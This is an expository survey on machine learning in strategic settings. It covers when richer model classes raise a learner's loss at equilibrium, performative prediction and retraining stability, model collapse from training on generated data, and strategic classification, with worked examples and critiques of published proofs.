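A learner that reads more features also has more information, and game theorists have long studied whether better information can hurt. *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games* (Basar and Ho, 1974) compares two models. In the first, two players share an objective but are penalized differently for their actions, and a more accurate measurement for either player lowers both players' losses. In the second, two firms sell the same product and have noisy estimates of demand. A firm with a better estimate earns more, and its rival earns less. The better-informed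 player therefore gains in both models, although Basar and Ho mention an earlier example in which both players do better when both are ignorant.

Papavassilopoulos and Tu, in *Further Informational Properties of the Nash and Stackelberg Solutions of LQG Games*, start from an example in which a player does worse after acquiring the opponent's information. They then give two conditions under which extra information does not hurt the player who receives it, in games with quadratic losses and normally distributed quantities. Either the player already knows everything the opponent knows, or the new information is uncorrelated with what both players know. They show that in both cases the opponent's equilibrium strategy stays the same. The better-informed player then minimises its loss over a larger set of strategies against an unchanged opponent, so the opponent's reaction adds nothing to that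 loss and the usual argument for enlargement applies.

### Which sources are safe

Handina and Mazumdar apply these ideas to learning. Their summary of the work, *Understanding Model Expressivity for Learning in Strategic Environments*, divides the process into three phases. The learner first selects a class, then trains, deploys and retrains models from it. Finally, the learner and the source reach an equilibrium.

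A richer class provably never does worse at equilibrium when the data source is passive or when the learner moves first, as in most models of strategic classification.

Their third safe case is the zero-sum game, in which whatever one side loses the other gains. An attacker who alters images only to make a classifier fail is an example. If such a game has a Nash equilibrium, the learner's loss there is

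min over θ of max over e of L(θ, e),

which is also what it would lose by leading. Adding rules can only lower this minimum. The opponent may still react in a way that damages the old rules, but the damage never exceeds the gain in fit. This agrees with experiments that Handina and Mazumdar cite, in which larger models did better in zero-sum games, much as they do in ordinary deep learning.

A larger class is safer when the source's interests are entirely opposed to the learner's than when they partly overlap. Loan applicants' interests partly overlap with the lender's, because they all want approval and the lender wants to approve those who will repay.

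### A regression in which the learner follows

Handina and Mazumdar show by example that a richer class can do worse when the learner follows. Each person has two features x, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and an outcome y = βᵀx. Before the learner fits a model, the people jointly commit to adding the same vector e to their features, so the learner sees x + e. They choose e to maximise their average prediction, knowing that the learner will minimise squared error on the data it sees.

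The poorer class contains the linear predictions θᵀ(x + e). If the people shift their features by a distance k in the direction of β, the learner responds by shrinking its coefficients, and the average prediction becomes k/(1 + k²) times ‖β‖, the length of β. That average is highest at k = 1, where the learner's loss is 0.5‖β‖².

The richer class adds a multiple of exp(−‖x + e‖²). The exponential is close to 1 for people whose reported features are near zero and close to 0 for people far away. This term helps a lot on the data with k = 1, where working through the paper's formulas gives a loss of only about 0.20‖β‖² and an average prediction of about 0.20‖β‖ instead of 0.50‖β‖. But the people foresee this and shift their features much further, to about k = 3.4, where few reported points are close enough to zero for the new term to help. The learner then loses about 0.78‖β‖².

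On these data the poorer class would have had a loss of about 0.92‖β‖². The richer class's better fit therefore lowers the loss by 0.14‖β‖², but the larger shift raises it by 0.42‖β‖². The people don't benefit either, because their average prediction after the larger shift is only about 0.23‖β‖, less than half what it was under the poorer class.

For the richer class, Handina and Mazumdar consider only shifts along β of at most 10 in either direction, and they don't prove that the people have no better shift outside that range. The result also depends on which parameter the learner adds. Neither class has a constant term. The richer class's extra parameter increases the loss by more than half, but adding a constant term to the linear class instead would let the learner subtract the effect of any shift exactly, reducing its loss to zero.

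### A population that responds with noise

Another example concerns people who object to the use of protected features. A share α of the population replaces its data with pure noise if the learner's predictions depend on these features, and otherwise reports truthfully. The richer class can use all features, and the poorer class can use only the unprotected ones.

Suppose there are two possible labels, and that on truthful data the best rule is wrong 5% of the time with all features and 15% with the permitted ones. Uniform noise doesn't change which label is more likely for any given person, so the learner keeps the same rule, but it is wrong about half of the noisy cases. With the richer class its error rate is

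0.05(1 − α) + 0.5α = 0.05 + 0.45α.

The richer class's error rate exceeds 15% once α, the share of the population that acts, is above about 22%. If 40% acts, the richer class has an error rate of 23%, while the poorer class stays at 15% because nobody has a reason to add noise. On the noisy data, the poorer class would have an error rate of 29%, so the richer class's better fit lowers error by 6 percentage points, but the noise it provokes raises error by 14.

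A learner with the richer class could promise to ignore the protected features. But if people believed the promise and reported truthfully, the learner could cut its error rate from 15% to 5% by using those features. Keeping the promise is therefore not an equilibrium, whereas removing the features from the class would prevent the learner from using them. The example assumes that people prefer adding noise whenever the learner uses protected features. In practice, they might find adding noise burdensome or hard to coordinate, and then α could be too small to matter.

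### The general theorem

Handina and Mazumdar also argue that harmful enlargement should be expected in a wide range of games. Their main theorem states that if a game's Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, the learner can restrict its class and reach an equilibrium with a lower loss. They call an outcome Pareto optimal if no other pair of actions gives the learner a lower loss without giving the source a higher one.

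The theorem makes several assumptions. Both losses must be smooth and convex in the two actions together. The equilibrium must lie inside the learner's class and not at its edge, and the source's best response must change when θ changes slightly. The game must also be strongly monotone. To check this last condition, collect the learner's gradient with respect to θ and the source's gradient with respect to e into one vector F(x), where x is the pair (θ, e). The condition is that, for some μ > 0 and any two pairs x and x′,

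⟨F(x) − F(x′), x − x′⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x′‖².

Roughly, each side's loss has to curve more strongly in its own action than the two sides' actions interact. This guarantees exactly one equilibrium.

The proof looks at M(θ) = L(θ, b(θ)), the learner's loss once the source has adapted to θ. It has four steps.

1. If the equilibrium (θ\*, e\*) isn't Pareto optimal, some other pair gives the learner a lower loss. As L is convex, its gradient at the equilibrium can't be zero. The part with respect to θ is zero, because θ\* is a best response inside the class. The part with respect to e, written ∇ₑL, must therefore be nonzero.
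2. The slope of M at θ\* is the rate at which the source's response changes with θ, multiplied by ∇ₑL. By assumption the first factor is nonzero, and by step 1 the second is too. The proof concludes that M has a nonzero slope.
3. The learner can then move a short distance downhill on M, to a rule θ′ with M(θ′) < M(θ\*).
4. To stop the learner from leaving θ′ again, the proof removes the rules that would look better than θ′ on the data b(θ′). The pair θ′ and b(θ′) is then a Nash equilibrium of the restricted game.

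In the quadratic game, the source's response changes by ½ for each unit of θ, and ∇ₑL equals e, which is ½ at the equilibrium. The slope of M at θ = 1 is therefore ½ × ½ = ¼, so lowering θ slightly reduces the learner's loss.

### A gap in the proof

The second step is valid when the source chooses a single number, as in the quadratic game. If the source's action has two or more dimensions, the first factor is a matrix and the second is a vector, and their product can be zero even when neither factor is. This happens when the learner can influence one aspect of the source's behaviour but a different aspect harms it.

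The following game, constructed here as a check on the proof, has this property. The learner picks θ between −1 and 1, and the source picks two numbers, u and w. Their losses are

learner: ½θ² + ½(w − 1)²

source: ½(u − θ/2)² + ½w² − θ.

The source's best response is u = θ/2 and w = 0, and the learner's is θ = 0. At the only equilibrium, θ, u and w are all zero, the learner's loss is 0.5 and the source's is 0. This isn't Pareto optimal, because with θ = 0.5, u = 0.25 and w = 0.5 the learner's loss would be 0.25 and the source's would be −0.375. The game also satisfies the theorem's other assumptions. But the source chooses w = 0 whatever the learner does, so the learner's loss under any restriction is ½θ² + ½. This is never below 0.5, so no restriction helps the learner and the theorem as stated is false.

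In this game a change in θ moves the source's response only along u, while the learner's loss depends only on w. The missing condition is that the product itself must be nonzero:

b′(θ\*)ᵀ ∇ₑL(θ\*, e\*) ≠ 0,

where b′ is the matrix of derivatives of the source's response. In words, a small change in the learner's rule must move the source in a way that changes the learner's loss. This holds automatically under the theorem's assumptions if the source chooses a single number. It also holds if the learner can push the source's response in every direction, which requires at least as many parameters in θ as in e.

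With this condition added, the proof no longer needs the equilibrium to fall short of Pareto optimality. Handina and Mazumdar suggest in their introduction that performance will tend to improve as the class grows when the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, but their proofs cover only the three safe cases. A change to the quadratic game shows that the suggestion fails in general. Suppose we add ½(θ − 1)² to the source's loss. The source can't affect this term, so its responses and all the losses in the table stay the same. But the source's loss is now zero at θ = 1 and e = 0.5 and positive at every other pair, so the equilibrium of the full game is Pareto optimal. Restricting the class to [0, 0.8] still lowers the learner's loss from 0.125 to 0.10.

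Pareto optimality depends partly on what the source wants the learner to do. Whether a restriction helps depends only on how the source responds and how much that response harms the learner, so a learner would need to find out those two things.

### From existence to practice

Even with the condition added, the theorem only guarantees that some helpful restriction exists. Handina and Mazumdar acknowledge that their construction uses the source's loss function, which the learner may not know. The restricted class is whatever remains after removing part of the parameter space, and it can have as many parameters as the original. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a smaller neural network or a model with fewer features would do better.

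The effect of restricting a class can be irregular, as in the paper's example from multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by acting in a shared environment. Two players move along a chain of 50 states, and each has two actions in every state. The learner's class contains the policies that play each action with probability at most p̄, where p̄ is between 0.5 and 1. With p̄ = 1 the learner can use any policy, and with p̄ = 0.5 it has to play both actions with equal probability.

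The payoffs make it best for the learner to play its first action as often as it can. The other player moves on to the next state only if the learner plays that action less often than some threshold. The thresholds fall from one state to the next, and later states are more valuable to the learner. A learner with a tight limit on how often it can play the first action therefore gets further along the chain than one with the full class, which stops at an early state.

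Handina and Mazumdar computed the learner's equilibrium payoff for different limits and discount factors, which set how much later rewards count. The payoff broadly rose as the class shrank, but not steadily. With a discount factor of 0.95, it rose and fell many times, so a learner that improved its limit in small steps could easily stop at a poor one. They designed the payoffs to produce this behaviour, so the example doesn't show how often it occurs elsewhere. They suggest that policies that always keep some randomness may sometimes give a higher equilibrium payoff than unrestricted ones.

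There is little evidence about how often restrictions help. The forum post *how often does taking away options help* reports that in small games defined by payoff tables, removing one of a player's options usually raises that player's payoff less than a third of the time, and raises the other player's payoff about half the time. These figures vary with the size of the game, and actual learning problems may be quite different. Still, the figures don't support shrinking a class without knowing anything about the source.

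### Learning which class to use

If the learner can't calculate which class is best, it can try several. Handina and Mazumdar propose a method for this called successive elimination. In every round, the learner plays with each remaining class for T steps and estimates its payoff at equilibrium, with a margin of error. It discards a class if even the optimistic estimate of its payoff is below the pessimistic estimate for some other class. It then roughly doubles T and repeats until one class remains.

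The guarantee assumes that the game is strongly monotone for every candidate class and that losses change at a bounded rate L (a Lipschitz constant) as the actions change. Both sides must also adjust by stochastic gradient descent, which means that each repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that a noisy estimate says will reduce its own loss. The steps shrink over time, and the learner uses a weighted average of the actions played, in which later actions count more. For n classes, the stated number of interactions needed to find the best one with probability at least 1 − δ is of order

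n(L² ln(n/δ) + L³) / (μ²Δ),

where Δ is the difference in equilibrium payoff between the best class and the runner-up.

This bound appears to understate how fast the required number of interactions grows as Δ shrinks. The proof shows that the squared distance between the averaged actions and the equilibrium shrinks as 1/T, then applies the same rate to the error in the learner's loss. But if the loss changes at a bounded rate, the error is only guaranteed to be at most proportional to the distance itself, which shrinks as 1/√T. The number of interactions should therefore grow with 1/Δ², so a difference one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many interactions to detect, rather than ten. The faster rate would be right if the learner's loss were flat around the equilibrium, but in the games where a restriction helps, a small change in the source's behaviour changes the learner's loss.

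Given more time, the method can still find the best candidate under its assumptions. The assumption about the source is harder to satisfy. Each trial has to last long enough for the source to adapt to the class on trial, and the source must adapt without looking ahead. Applicants who knew that a lender was comparing two kinds of software could report honestly while the lender tested the one they preferred and add noise while it tested the other. The lender would then choose the class the applicants preferred, even if the other would have been better after the trial.

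## Retraining on data that the model has changed

Few lenders run trials of whole classes. When a model becomes less accurate, lenders usually refit it on recent data and deploy the result. If the source reacts to the model, this can start a cycle of refits like the one with the card rule. The effect of a larger class then depends on whether the learner stops at the model that best fits its current data or at the model with the lowest loss once the source has responded.

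### Optimal and stable models

In the framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the distribution map from each model θ to its data D(θ) stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. Let R(φ, θ) be the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. The performative risk of θ is then

PR(θ) = R(θ, θ).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest PR(θ) in the class. A performatively stable model θₛ is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so R(θₛ, θₛ) ≤ R(θₛ, θ) for every θ in the class. If D(θ) describes the source's best response, the optimal model is the one a learner would pick if it moved first. The stable model corresponds to an equilibrium in which, according to *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the decision-maker has no incentive to select another model.

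The stable and optimal models can differ even in a very simple problem. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a learner predicts the probability that a coin lands heads, given a feature X that is 1 or −1. The learner's prediction is ½ + θX, and the actual probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the stable model predicts a 64.3% chance of heads when X = 1, which matches the actual probability. The optimal model predicts 75%, although the actual probability is then only 67.5%. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.225 against 0.230, because a larger θ makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

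### When retraining settles

Retraining replaces the deployed model θₜ with the model that minimises R(θₜ, θ) over the class. If this procedure stops, the final model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three constants.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes. For any two models θ and θ′, the earth mover's distance between the distributions D(θ) and D(θ′) must be at most ε‖θ − θ′‖. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.

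The constant γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) on data point z is γ-strongly convex if

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

If either θ or z moves by some distance, the gradient of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times that distance.

By the theorem, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point if ε < γ/β. If the deployed model moves by a distance r, the data move by at most εr and the gradient changes by at most εβr. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the best fit then moves by at most (εβ/γ)r. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. If εβ/γ is ½, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

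Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y equals εθ for some positive ε, and the loss is yθ, which has no curvature. The loss is smallest at θ = −1 when y is positive and at θ = 1 when y is negative, so retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

When a data source reacts in jumps, there may be no stable model. In another of their examples, the learner minimises (y − θ)² over [0, 1], and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of 1 every time, while θ = ½ would lose only 0.25. Restricting the class to [½, 1] solves this problem, because the outcome is then always 0 and the learner settles on ½ at the first refit. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that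 most earlier work on convergence assumed that the data does not jump in this way as the model changes.

The conditions are stricter when the learner sees only samples. If it refits on fresh samples each round, the theorem requires ε < γ/(2β), and the number of samples per round grows as 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where δ is how far the result may be from the stable model and m is the dimension of the data. In ten dimensions, halving δ multiplies the number of samples by about a thousand.

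Convergence alone doesn't make the stable model a good one. But if the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit, every stable model θₛ lies close to every optimal model θₒ:

‖θₒ − θₛ‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

Let r be this distance. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is at least (γ/2)r² higher than the stable model's, because of the curvature. Moving to the data that the optimal model produces can lower its loss by at most L_zεr. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so (γ/2)r² is at most L_zεr, which gives the bound.

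### Larger classes

Adding models to the class never raises the optimal model's performative risk, because every old model keeps its value of PR(θ). For the same reason, a larger class is safe for a learner that leads.

Stable models have no such guarantee, because refitting can replace a model with one that fits the current data better but leads to worse data. The condition ε < γ/β does not prevent this. The earlier two-number game satisfies it, with ε = ½ and γ = β = 1, but the learner still ends with a higher loss when choosing from the class [0, 1] than from [0, 0.8].

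However, the distance bound limits how much harm a larger class can do. If the loss also changes by at most L_θ when θ moves by one unit, the stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimal model's by at most

2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ.

The richer class's optimal model does at least as well as any model in the poorer class, including that class's stable model. The richer class's stable model can therefore do worse than the poorer class's stable model by at most this amount, with the constants taken over the richer class. The bound shrinks to zero as the source becomes less sensitive, but it can be very loose. In the game above, it is 0.625, while the actual harm is 0.025.

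### An estimate that moves the average

Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the average rent in a town, and landlords charge more when the estimate is higher. The average rent becomes 1 + εθ, and the spread around it stays the same. With squared loss, the loss above the unavoidable part that comes from this spread is

(1 + εθ − θ)².

The website's class contains the estimates from 0 to B, so a larger B means a richer class. At each refit, the website publishes the current average or B, whichever is smaller. Squared loss has γ = β = 2, so the convergence theorem requires ε < 1.

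With ε = 0.5 and no effective limit, a website that starts from 0 publishes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and its estimates approach 2, where the estimate and the average agree. With ε = 1.5, it publishes 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.125, and its estimates keep rising until they reach B. Each increase of 1 in the estimate raises the average by 1.5, so the estimate stays below the average.

| Upper limit B | Excess loss after retraining, ε = 0.5 | Excess loss after retraining, ε = 1.5 |
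|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 36 |

When ε = 1.5, the optimal estimate is 0 in every class, with an excess loss of 1. Enlarging the class leaves the optimal model's loss unchanged but makes the stable model's loss grow without limit. (A stable model still exists for every B, even though ε is too large for the theorem, because the class is bounded and the loss is convex.)

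The effects of fit and reaction can both be large. Raising B from 2 to 10 moves the average rent from 4 to 16. On the new data, the best estimate up to 2 has an excess loss of 196, and the richer class's better fit reduces this by 160. But the reaction has raised the poorer class's excess loss from 4 to 196, an increase of 192, so the website's excess loss rises by 32 overall.

In this case a narrow class keeps retraining stable because it stops the estimate from following the average upwards. When the source is less sensitive, the same restriction can increase the loss. With ε = 0.5, for example, a limit of 1 adds 0.25 to the website's loss. The website would have to know roughly how landlords respond to choose the limit.

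Penalizing large estimates has a similar effect to limiting them. Perdomo and colleagues suggest a quadratic penalty for losses that lack curvature. If the website adds λθ² to its loss when it refits, it publishes the average divided by 1 + λ. With ε = 1.5, retraining then converges for any λ above 0.5. At λ = 4, the estimate settles at about 0.29, with an excess loss of 1.31, close to the best possible value of 1.

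### The price in samples when the source reacts

Whether a reactive source increases the number of samples needed to learn a rich class depends on the type of reaction, as Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) find in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*. They study rules that predict a label of 1 or −1 when the label reacts to the prediction. If a person's original probability of label 1 is p, it becomes a₁p + a₂ after a prediction of 1 and a₃p + a₄ after a prediction of −1.

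A learner that knows these four numbers can estimate any rule's performative risk from records collected before deployment. Kirev and colleagues show that, given enough records, the rule with the lowest estimate has a risk close to that of the best rule in the class. Their bound on the gap includes a coefficient times the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its rules can fit random labels. The coefficient is 2 for a passive source.

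In their traffic example, a forecast of heavy traffic multiplies its probability by a, as drivers avoid the road. A forecast of light traffic changes the probability from p to (1 − b)p + b. Their formula then gives a coefficient of 2·max(a, 1 − b), or 1.2 when a = 0.5 and b = 0.4. In general, it can be rewritten as

2·max( |1 − a₂ − a₄|, |1 − a₁ − a₂ − a₃ − a₄| ).

This never exceeds 2 as long as the new probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so reactions of this type never raise the coefficient. The coefficient measures how much the choice of prediction can change the probability of an error. When predictions make themselves less likely to come true, right and wrong predictions differ less in their results, and random patterns in the sample have less influence on the choice of rule.

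The same doesn't hold when people's features change too. Kirev and colleagues' bound for this case has a coefficient of 2M, where M is the largest factor by which deployment can multiply the frequency of any kind of data point. If a rule makes some kind of application five times as common, the coefficient is at least 10.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less about the form of the reaction. A learner refits on the same n people, of whom at most m change in each round. The paper's bound on the fitted model's excess risk is the sum of three terms. The first accounts for ordinary sampling error. The second grows with the richness of the class, measured by covering numbers, which count the models needed so that every model in the class is close to one of them. Both terms vanish as n grows. The third term grows with m/n, the share of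 people who react, and vanishes only if that share does. It can also grow exponentially with the number of refits if the source and the fitted model are sensitive enough to each other.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their theory with administrative data on German job seekers. Job centres may give job training to people whom a model classifies as likely to stay unemployed, which then changes their prospects. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had changed in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. The researchers calculated, with 95% confidence, that a logistic regression refitted on the changed data has a loss on the original population at most 0.3 nats above its training loss. Sampling error accounts for about 0.01 of this bound and the data's reaction to the model for 0.29.

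An allowance of 0.3 nats is large, since a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.69. It is also an upper limit, so the actual gap may be far smaller. The researchers call the exercise an illustration because they had no record of predictions that job centres had actually used, and some of the 1,816 people would presumably have changed anyway. The bound they used here has no term for class richness, so the figures can't be used to compare the effects of richness and reaction.

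Even where both terms appear, the bounds don't show how a larger class affects the reaction. They take the number of people who react as given, but a richer class might make more people react. When the population reacts, they also measure excess risk against the best model on the data that the deployed model has already shifted, so every stable model has zero excess risk. With ε = 1.5, the rent website has zero excess risk at both B = 2 and B = 10, although its loss above the unavoidable part is 4 at B = 2 and 36 at B = 10. A richer class can therefore cause a much worse shift even when the bounds guarantee low excess risk.

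### Models trained on their own outputs

This kind of feedback can occur even when nobody is responding to incentives. When text or images from a generative model enter its successor's training data, the successor learns partly from the first model's errors. The goal is still to model real data, so researchers test each generation on real data, and the model's outputs change only the training data.

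*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) describes the process as a random walk. In its simplest example, each generation estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from n points that the previous generation produced. Each generation adds an independent error with variance 1/n, so after T generations the variance of the estimate is T/n. This resembles the rent example with ε = 1 and no fixed component, because the new data are centred on the last model's estimate and nothing pulls the estimate back towards the true mean.

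Larger samples slow the drift. If the number of points doubles every generation, the variance never exceeds 2/n. Xu and colleagues show for a broad range of models that the sample has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased.

Researchers call this sort of degradation model collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, ask whether larger models suffer more from it. They start with a linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data, in which the synthetic labels follow a slightly wrong rule. If the number of examples n is large compared with the number of features d, the error on real data is about

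σ²d/n + s²c²,

where σ² is the noise in the labels, s is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the synthetic rule is. More data reduce only the first term. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, in the sense that the error stops falling. But the level at which it stops depends on the square of the share. With c² = 1, a share of 10% adds 0.01 to the error and a share of 1% adds only 0.0001.

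To vary model size, they pass the inputs through a fixed layer of m random features and fit only the final weights. In one experiment they used 500 training examples with 600 inputs each, and 50, 200 or 400 of the examples were synthetic. The largest models did best when the synthetic data were of high quality, and models of intermediate size did best when quality was low. Very small models never did best, because they already did badly on real data alone.

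Their theory predicts that increasing a model's size tends to make collapse worse up to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. Beyond that threshold, increasing the size may reduce the damage but doesn't remove it.

Dohmatob and colleagues also tested language models on simple children's stories. They trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers (up to 204 million parameters) only on synthetic stories generated by a 12-layer GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. The larger models had lower loss on real test stories when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but the smaller ones did better above about 30 billion. This is consistent with the theory, because the size a model needs to fit every example grows with the amount of data, so a given model can start above that threshold and end below it. However,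 they inferred the threshold's position from these results, and comparing three models that differ only in depth is a small test.

All three models in this experiment trained on stories from the same generator, so the larger ones did not cause the data to be worse. But the training data differed from the test data, and the larger models learned more of the generator's errors because they fit the training data more closely. The results show how a richer class can do harm once feedback has distorted the data, but they don't show that a richer class causes more distortion.

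Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that most studies of repeated training discard the old data in every generation. They trained successive language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the loss on real stories rose with each generation. When they kept the real stories and added each generation's output, the loss stayed level or fell at every model size. Models trained on equally large but purely synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly, so extra data alone didn't explain the difference.

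The example of the normal mean shows why keeping old data helps. If the estimate averages everything collected so far, the error in the t-th batch moves the estimate by only 1/t as much. The total variance then stays below about 1.64/n, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression, but the error of their image models kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and generated faces lost details such as glasses.

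These findings are compatible with those of Dohmatob and colleagues, because an error can stay bounded over generations and still stop improving as the dataset grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications for the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of "model collapse", some of them in conflict. For example, one group trained an image generator repeatedly, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The group called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw no collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer co-wrote both the accumulation study and the review, so the review isn't an independent judgment of that dispute, but the difference in definitions is easy to check.

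### Estimating the response

If a learner knew the distribution map, it could minimise the performative risk directly, and a richer class would be safe. In the rent example with ε = 1.5, the website could publish 0 and then 1, observe average rents of 1 and 2.5, and work out how rents respond and that 0 is the best estimate. This works only if the website already knows that the response is a straight line and waits for landlords to adjust fully. Rodemann and colleagues allow the next distribution to depend on the current one as well as on the model, so the same estimate could have different effects depending on what the website had published before.

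A richer class makes the response harder to learn. Even if the response is linear, learning it generally takes k + 1 deployments when the model has k adjustable parameters, and some of those deployments may have bad results. A richer class may also contain models far from any the learner has tried. If the website observes 200 rents at each of its two estimates, and rents have a standard deviation of 1, its estimate of ε has a standard error of 0.1, so its prediction of the average rent at θ = 10 has a standard error of about 1.

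The optimal model can be hard to find even when the learner knows how the data will respond. Perdomo and colleagues show that performative risk can be concave in θ even when retraining converges. A concave function on an interval has its minimum at an endpoint, but a learner that lowers the risk in small steps may reach the wrong one.

The method of Kirev and colleagues needs no trial deployments, but the learner has to know in advance how labels respond. In tests with simulated reactions on credit and income data, the method outperformed ordinary fitting when the reaction was strong. On the credit data, repeated refitting converged to the same classifier under one simulated reaction and oscillated between two classifiers under another. Under the strongest reactions, the method's accuracy approached 100% because it chose self-fulfilling predictions, so a low performative risk is little evidence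 that the outcomes are good for the people concerned.

More records can't remove the error caused by imprecise knowledge of the response. Kirev and colleagues prove that if the learner knows a₁ to a₄ only within intervals of total width w, then for any learning method there are cases in which, with probability at least one half, its error exceeds that of the best rule by at least w/4. For a total width of 0.2, that is at least five percentage points. Their extension to changing features also assumes that deployment creates no new kinds of data point, so it doesn't cover applicants who submit files unlike any the lender has seen.

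Rodemann and colleagues propose a more cautious approach for a learner that doesn't know the form of the response. The learner keeps the model fitted before anyone reacted and uses later data only to estimate how many people react. Among the models they consider, this one has the tightest guarantee, but the guarantee is about excess risk, not about finding the optimal model.

A learner that finds the optimal model also has to stop refitting in the usual way. When the rent website publishes 0, the average rent is 1, so a routine refit would raise the estimate to 1 and restart the climb.

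## People who change their features to get a favourable decision

A website that keeps refitting its rent estimate ends up responding to its own effect on the market. A lender can avoid this by working out how applicants will respond to each rule, publishing one rule and keeping to it. Hardt and colleagues introduced the problem of choosing such a rule under the name strategic classification. Because the lender accounts for applicants' responses before choosing, adding rules to its class can't raise the lowest loss it could reach with unlimited data. But the extra rules may lower that loss by much less than they would if the data source didn't react, and finding the best rule can take far more records.

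### From a published rule to an induced class

Once the lender has published its rule, an applicant who would be refused submits whichever passing file takes the least effort to produce, if approval is worth more to her than that effort. The change doesn't affect her ability to repay, so the lender's decision is right if it matches the outcome for her true file.

Each rule has an induced rule, which accepts an applicant's true features if the applicant can change them into features that the published rule accepts. If applicants can raise a credit score by up to 5 points, publishing "accept 50 or more" induces the rule "accept true scores of 45 or more". The induced class consists of the induced rules of all hypotheses in the original class.

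*Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes the case most research has covered, in which a straight boundary separates acceptance from refusal and the effort of a change is measured by how far a person's features move. Everyone who moves goes in the same direction, and the boundary shifts by the distance people are willing to go. The induced class is again the class of straight boundaries. If applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 5 points, a lender that wants to accept true scores of 50 or more can publish a cutoff of 55 without losing accuracy.

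The lender does have to allow for the movement when fitting the rule. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, give an example with three possible files, A, B and C. Half of the applicants have file A and should be refused, and half have file B and should be accepted. Applicants with A can submit B instead, and applicants with B can submit C, but applicants with A can't submit C. Ordinary fitting chooses a rule that accepts B and refuses A. Everyone with file A then submits B, and the rule is wrong about half of the applicants. A rule that accepts only C makes no errors.

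This example also shows that a richer class can help more when people move. With a passive source, how a rule treats C makes no difference, because nobody has that file. Once people can move, adding rules that accept C to a class whose rules all refuse it lowers the smallest possible error rate from 50% to zero.

### A group that no rule can single out

Flexible rules are most useful when the people the lender wants form an irregular group. Suppose a lender scores applicants on one number, and their true scores are spread evenly between −2 and 2. Applicants between −0.5 and 0.5 will repay and the others will default, perhaps because very low and very high spending are both signs of financial trouble. Everyone can shift their score by up to 1.

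If the lender refuses everyone, its error rate is 25%, because a quarter of applicants would have repaid. If it accepts some score a that a qualified person can reach, everyone between a − 1 and a + 1 can get in. This range is two units wide and the qualified group only one, so at least one unit of unqualified people, also a quarter of the population, gets in. (If the range extends past the end of the population, it covers at most half of the qualified group, and the error is larger.) Therefore, no rule can have an error rate below 25%.

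| Class | Lowest error if nobody moves | Lowest error if everyone can move by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| one cut-off | 25% | 25% |
| one interval | 0% | 25% |
| all possible rules | 0% | 25% |

Going from cut-offs to intervals removes every error when the source is passive, but none when people can change their features. The richer class does no worse than the simpler one here, but a lender that paid for more flexible software would gain nothing from it.

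The result depends on the qualified group being narrow. If everyone between −1.5 and 1.5 would repay, the lender could accept only scores between −0.5 and 0.5, and exactly the qualified people would get in. The lender can also exclude a narrow group, such as when only people between −0.5 and 0.5 would default. It could then accept only scores of at most −1.5 or at least 1.5, which nobody inside the excluded range can reach.

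Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld extend this reasoning to any number of features. If people can move a distance of up to α, a rule ends up accepting everyone whose true file is within α of a file it accepts. The region of accepted true files is therefore a union of balls of radius α. It can't be smaller than one such ball, and it can't contain an isolated narrow strip or an outward-pointing corner.

Their formula for how movement changes a boundary uses its curvature κ, which for a circle is 1 divided by the radius. κ is positive where the accepted region bulges outwards. At an ordinary point on the boundary, the curvature after people have moved is

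κ / (1 + ακ).

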